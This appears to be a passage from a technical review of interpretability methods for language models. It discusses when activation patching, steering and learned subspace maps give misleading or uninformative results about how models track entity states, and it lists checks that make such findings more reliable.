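Sometimes the intervention method doesn't work at all. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, studied Qwen3.5-4B as it reasoned in writing about several candidate answers. Just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate, a probe could predict that candidate with 96.6% accuracy, but a probe for the final answer did little better than chance. To test whether the model used the information the probes decoded, the researchers steered the model's layer-20 vectors along a direction taken from the probe.

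The researchers first tested steering at the position where the model gives its answer. Steering towards a different candidate should have changed the answer, but it changed none of the 400 answers. At other positions, steering changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases, so it was affecting the model's output. Under a rule they had set in advance, the researchers drew no conclusion from the steering experiment.

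At the same layer, Han and colleagues then replaced the whole vector just before a mention of one candidate with the vector from just before a mention of another. The model named the other candidate in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the new vector came from a random position. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. These vectors affect the next mention, but the success of the swap doesn't explain why steering failed. The steering direction might have missed part of the information the model uses, that information might be encoded nonlinearly, or steering might have produced unnatural vectors.

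The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases after the exchange, compared with 0.3% without any intervention. Han and colleagues don't conclude from this that the final answer doesn't depend on the vector, because the experiment was exploratory and they had not decided beforehand how small an effect would count as none. The strong effect on the next mention doesn't validate the null result either, since a vector just before a word has to carry what the model needs to produce that word.

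### Checks that make a null informative

The following checks address most of these problems:

1. Run a positive control at the same token. An edit of the same kind should change some other answer that is known to depend on that token.
2. Change all the likely copies together, as well as one at a time. For self-repair, hold suspected backup heads at their normal outputs during the intervention. When Gong and colleagues did this, the lead of "Mary" over "John" fell sharply.
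3. Repeat the intervention at each layer and over ranges of layers. A range that continues to the top stops later layers from restoring the state.
4. Compare the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. Otherwise, a small effect might be due to general damage.
5. Work out the smallest effect that the test could have detected.

The last check depends partly on the number of prompts. If an intervention would change the answer on a share p of all prompts, the chance of seeing no change in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. So if no answer changes in 100 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 400 prompts, it could be as high as about 0.75%.

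More prompts don't help if the intervention itself is too weak. One way to test its strength is to add a signal of known size, as Han and colleagues did for their final-answer probe. They added a vector for the correct candidate to the model's activations. With the vector at a tenth of full strength, the probe's accuracy was 31.7%, compared with 22.1% without it. The probe would have detected a signal of that strength in that direction, but perhaps not one in a different form. An equivalent test for an intervention would be to copy only a fraction of the difference between two vectors at a token the model is known to use, and find the smallest fraction that affects the answer.

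### How the two nulls do on these checks

| Check | Remove tag at the box number | Prior-entity slot |
|---|---|---|
| Positive control at the same token | Passes: erasing the tag for an added object works | Passes: the answer to "Who came after Alice?" changes |
| All copies changed together | Fails: the experiments erase one token's tag at a time | Fails: Alice's own tokens stay as they were |
| All layers covered | Passes | Passes if the null tests copied every layer, as the positive control did |
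| Matched random directions | No such control described | Not needed, because the patch replaces whole vectors |
| Able to detect a small effect | Fails: the test scores only the written answer | Partly passes: the test measures logits but sets no threshold |

The check on layers is most thorough for the remove tag. In CodeLlama-13B, Tang and colleagues erased the tag at single layers, at all layers up to a chosen one, and at all layers from a chosen one upward. Each time, the model still left the jar out of its answer. This makes it unlikely that they intervened too late or that a higher layer restored the tag.

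The positive control is less conclusive because it doesn't show that the probe found the direction the model would use for a removal. The lack of a random control also matters mainly here, because removing random directions might also have made the added object disappear.

The test's main weakness is that it counted a success only if the jar reappeared in the written answer, so it would have missed a smaller change. There is some reason to expect one, because removing an object from the box in question lowers the object's rank more than removing it from another box does. This difference requires information about which box the object was removed from, and the tag at the number is an obvious candidate for the source. One could test this by erasing that tag and measuring the logit of "jar". If the extra suppression disappeared, the model would be using the tag, but too weakly to determine the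 answer.

The evidence on the prior-entity slot is stronger. Bogdan and Lindsey exchanged whole vectors, so incomplete erasure and a wrong probe direction can't explain the null result for whether anyone is tall. Patches at Alice's own tokens succeeded, so the prompts and the measure could reveal an effect. If the slot encodes Alice's trait in these short lists, the null result is good evidence that the slot has little influence on that answer while Alice's own tokens are available.

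## When can a successful intervention mislead?

A successful intervention doesn't prove that the model uses the entity state. If a patch at some token produces the predicted answer, something in the patched vector affected that answer. But it could be something other than the entity state, or something that the model never uses in a normal run.

### What a whole vector brings with it

Suppose the base prompt says "Move the jar from Box 2 to Box 5", and the source prompt moves the jar to Box 6 instead. We copy the vector at the final number from the source run into the base run and ask what Box 6 contains, and the model now includes the jar in its answer. The copied vector could carry the wording (the number "6"), the operation (the jar goes to Box 6), a binding marker for Box 6, or the state (everything Box 6 now holds). All of these differ between the two prompts, and the patch copies them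 together, so any of them could explain why the jar appears. The patch shows that the vector at that position and layer affects the answer, but not which of this information the later tokens use.

As with the swap, we need source prompts for which the candidates predict different answers, such as one in which Box 6 starts with a different object. More prompts of the same kind won't help, because the candidates predict the same answer for all of them.

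*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists patching correlated variables together among the main risks of the method. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes a way to separate two such variables in multiple-choice questions, the symbol of the correct option and its content. One kind of source prompt changes the symbol, and another changes the content. A vector that carries only the symbol should change the answer when it is taken from the first kind of prompt but not the second.

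### How a subspace patch can create its own effect

Patching only the directions that encode the state should avoid this problem but introduces another, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls an interpretability illusion.

For example, a vector might have two coordinates, a and b. Coordinate a tracks the state, with a value of −1 when Box R holds the sock and 1 when it holds the toy. Later layers read only b. A positive b would push the answer towards "toy", but b is 0 in every normal run. The base vector is (−1, 0) and the source vector is (1, 0).

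Now we patch along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The source vector minus the base vector is (2, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding that component to the base vector gives (0, 1).

| What we patch | Resulting vector | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate a | (1, 0) | No |
| Coordinate b | (−1, 0) | No |
| The whole vector | (1, 0) | No |
| The diagonal | (0, 1) | Yes, through b |

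The diagonal patch turns part of the difference in a into a change in b. In Makelov and colleagues' terms, direction a is *causally disconnected* and direction b is *dormant*. Distributed alignment search selects directions by their effect on the answer, so it would choose the diagonal here, even though the model never uses a to produce an answer.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small, on sentences where Mary and John go to the store and John gives Mary a drink. The model needs information about whether the repeated name, John, came first or second in the opening. At the last token, they searched for a direction that carries this information inside the feed-forward layer of layer 8, and for another in the residual stream after it. The feed-forward layer has 3,072 hidden values but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions are causally disconnected.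 In the residual stream, they treated any direction that the three main name-copying heads can't read as disconnected.

The table shows what share of the correct name's lead over the repeated name each patch removed. A negative number means the patch increased the lead.

| What they patched | Lead removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer, all hidden values | −8% | 0.0% |
| Feed-forward layer, the direction found | 46.7% | 4.2% |
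| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, the direction found | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The feed-forward direction behaves much like the diagonal. Patching along it removes almost half the lead, but patching the whole layer removes none, and most of the effect disappears without the disconnected part. The residual-stream direction passes both tests. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective feed-forward direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so the existence of such a direction is weak evidence of what the layer has learned. They expect similar directions in most feed-forward layers that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream.

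### The reply, and what it leaves standing

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They mainly argue that a good direction can fail the test of removing the disconnected part. Their example is a toy network from Makelov et al., which copies a number x into three hidden units as (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit clearly carries the signal, because patching it from a source run where x is 5 into a base run where x is 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But once they remove the part of that unit's direction that the output ignores, the patch raises the output only to 1.8.

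This number depends on whether the direction is rescaled after part of it is removed. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and a patch normally uses a direction of length 1. Restoring that length returns the output to 5. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the loss larger, but here it eliminates the loss. However, the rescaled test also gives 5 for the illusory direction in this network, the diagonal of the first two units. The network's single output depends on a single direction, so removing the ignored part always leaves that same direction. The test therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones here, with or without rescaling, so Wu and colleagues are right that failing it isn't proof of an illusion.

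Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Intervening on the feed-forward direction changed only 4.2% of answers, in a model that does the task correctly 91.6% of the time, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. When they repeated the search, they got an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward layer. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit measure because several components often contribute to the same function, and three that each remove half of the original answer's lead would together change the answer.

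So both groups think the feed-forward layer contributes little to this task, but they disagree about whether the method would mislead anyone. A researcher who counts changed answers would dismiss the direction, but one who reports that it removes 46.7% of the lead might not. Logit-based scores have this drawback, but they are useful for detecting effects that IIA misses.

Makelov and colleagues also found such directions for facts, such as one that makes GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts. A direction trained that way only has to make the model return the source prompt's answer, which almost any patch that works will do. The objection doesn't apply to the experiment with Mary and John, which tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence templates.

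The most useful comparison for a patch along one direction is a patch of the whole vector at the same place. If the one-direction patch works and the whole-vector patch doesn't, the effect is suspect. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports both, but notes that a partial patch can have a stronger effect than a full one. This also happened with the residual-stream direction in GPT-2, so a stronger partial effect isn't enough to show an illusion.

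Researchers can also compare the direction they found with the one that later components read. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues worked out which direction most shifts the name-copying heads' attention between the two names. Its cosine similarity with the direction they had found was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. They also recommend searching in the residual stream, because every update to a token's vector has to pass through it.

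### Activations that the model never produces

The vector (0, 1) in the two-dimensional example never occurs in a normal run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows how easily interventions produce such vectors. Suppose a model's natural vectors fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. The researchers measured how far vectors departed from the natural range under three common methods, including adding an average difference, as Feng and Steinhardt did to exchange binding IDs.

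An unnatural vector can produce the predicted answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. In one of the paper's examples, a small network recognises class A with two hidden units, each of which responds to some members of the class. Adding the average difference between the classes to a member of class B makes the network answer "A" without activating either unit. The answer comes from a third unit that is inactive for every natural member of both classes. In another example, the same altered vector gives the expected answer in one context and an unrelated answer in another, which is a good reason to ask several questions after each patch.

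An intervention that moves a vector outside its natural range can still give a valid result. If the unusual part of the vector lies along directions that later layers don't use, it can't affect what they compute. Copying a whole vector from a source run also reduces the risk of a misleading result somewhat, because the model did produce that vector, although perhaps never after this text. Steering, as in the test for neighbours with opposite traits, doesn't reduce the risk in this way, because it can create a vector that the model never produces.

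Researchers can check how far an intervention moves the activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that altered vectors in Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. These numbers offer limited reassurance, because vectors from different prompts also had similarities mostly between 0.997 and 1.000. Cosine similarity barely distinguished one prompt from another, so it could easily miss an unnatural change along a single direction. The paper's better argument is that the interventions moved activations about equally far at several positions but affected the answer at only one of them.

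Another option is to train the search to avoid unnatural vectors, which *Addressing divergent representations* does by penalizing distance from natural vectors that have the intended values. In a synthetic task, this reduced the gap between patched and natural vectors from 0.032 to 0.007 and kept IIA above 99%. Searches that stayed closer to natural vectors also tended to work better on new classes. But a small departure can still activate a hidden route. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides a benchmark for methods that try to detect such routes. It modifies real models by adding pathways that have no effect on the benchmark's prompts without an intervention. Because the researchers added these pathways themselves, they know which successful interventions depend on them.

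### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

Distributed alignment search rotates a vector before replacing part of it. More flexible transformations might be needed if a model encodes the state nonlinearly. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the transformation can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions.

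One of these assumptions is that different inputs have different vectors, which Nikolaou and colleagues proved for almost all transformers. A flexible enough map can then identify both prompts from their vectors, compute the hypothetical algorithm's output, and return a vector that makes the network produce that output. The map rather than the network is then computing the algorithm's output, just as a powerful probe can compute a state that the model hasn't.

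This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models on the task with two names, using a hypothesis about the order of the names. With a flexible map, IIA reached 100% even in models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores throughout training. Rotations did so only once training had finished.

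One reply is that a map has to work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested a map on separate sets of names, its score was low. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that such a map gives control over a network, but argues that it is a good explanation only if it helps predict the network's behavior in unfamiliar situations. For example, a map trained on boxes with socks and toys should also work with cups and pens, with more boxes, and with differently worded operations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in the network each variable is.

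Another reply is to allow only linear maps, but these can mislead too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (*Parasite Features*, 2026) trained a map on Pythia-1B for an absurd rule of grammar, in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". The map was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two coordinates. It let them control the verb's number by patching the subject's gender, although the model follows no such rule. As with the diagonal, the map joined a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. Both directions can be active in normal runs, so looking for disconnected or dormant parts may not reveal the problem.

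Sutter and colleagues also found a more plausible-looking case in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. The same kind of map seemed to locate a "carry the one" variable, so that patching could change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But removing both of the map's dimensions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Because other components might have compensated for the loss, they also moved vectors around the two-dimensional plane and recorded how the output changed. For subject-verb agreement, the natural vectors for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the carry, the natural vectors all lay in a region where the output didn't change, and only patched vectors reached the regions where it did.

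These objections apply to learned maps. Oh and Demberg replaced the whole vector at the full stop after a swap, so their patch had no map that could overfit. Its weakness is that it transfers everything in the vector, not just any entity state.

### When a position matters but the state isn't decodable

Even a real effect doesn't show that the patched token carries the state. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) demonstrated this in a vision transformer that counts objects. The model cuts an image into square tiles and treats each one as a token. An extra token, CLS, collects information from the whole image and provides the answer. Every token can attend to every other, unlike in a decoder-only language model.

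Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer model to count between one and ten black shapes until it made no errors. They then patched between pairs of images. In their main example, one image contained a square and a rectangle, and the other contained only the square. The square's tile looks the same in both images, so its token should differ only in information from the rest of the image. Copying this token from the two-object run into the one-object run in the middle layers changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, and copying it the other way changed the answer from 2 to 1. They also trained linear probes to read the total count from single tokens.

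| Token | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Poorly | Yes |
| Object | Final | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Middle | Yes, about 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Final | Yes | Yes |

The general pattern held for 20 pairs of images. In the final layers, even the tokens for empty background encoded the count well. Patching the object tokens there had little effect, presumably because the relevant information had already moved into CLS. The architecture guarantees that such a patch has little effect in the last layer, since no later layer can move information into CLS. In the middle layers, CLS already encodes the count, but other tokens may still be adding information to it, so a patch to CLS there doesn't last. Huang and Chang present this account as preliminary.

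Tests on images with more objects suggest that each object's token in the middle layers carries evidence that there are other objects, which the model apparently combines later. When Huang and Chang copied the rectangle's token from an image with three objects into one with only the rectangle, the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 3. With four objects, copying the tokens of the rectangle and one square raised it to 3 at some layers, and no combination they tried gave 4. If a token held the total, copying it should have transferred the total.

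The probes may also exaggerate the contrast. They were trained to distinguish ten counts from 768-entry vectors, using only 750 images, while the patch in the main example only had to change the answer from 1 to 2. A token could encode enough information for that change and still give a poor probe score.

A patch in a swap sentence can succeed at a position where a probe for the new contents fails. The model uses the information at that position, but we still don't know whether that information is the state, part of it, or only an instruction for working it out.

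### What a success needs beside it

A successful intervention is more convincing if researchers predicted a specific answer beforehand, preferably one that neither prompt gives without a patch, like "beer" in the experiment by Prakash and colleagues. The patch can't simply have copied such an answer from the source prompt, and general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce it repeatedly. The prediction should also hold for objects and phrasings that weren't used to find the patch. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends checking that removing the proposed mechanism destroys the behaviour.

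The experiment also needs source prompts that change only one of the things the vector might encode, as in Oh and Demberg's control with the egg.

Finally, the altered activations should resemble natural ones that have the *intended* state. Suppose a subspace patch at the full stop changes the answer about R from "sock" to "toy". We can compare the patched vectors with those from stories where R holds the toy, looking at both their values along the patched directions and the answers they produce. If the patched vectors produce "toy" only because they lie far outside the natural range, the patch probably changes the answer through a mechanism the model doesn't use on unpatched stories.
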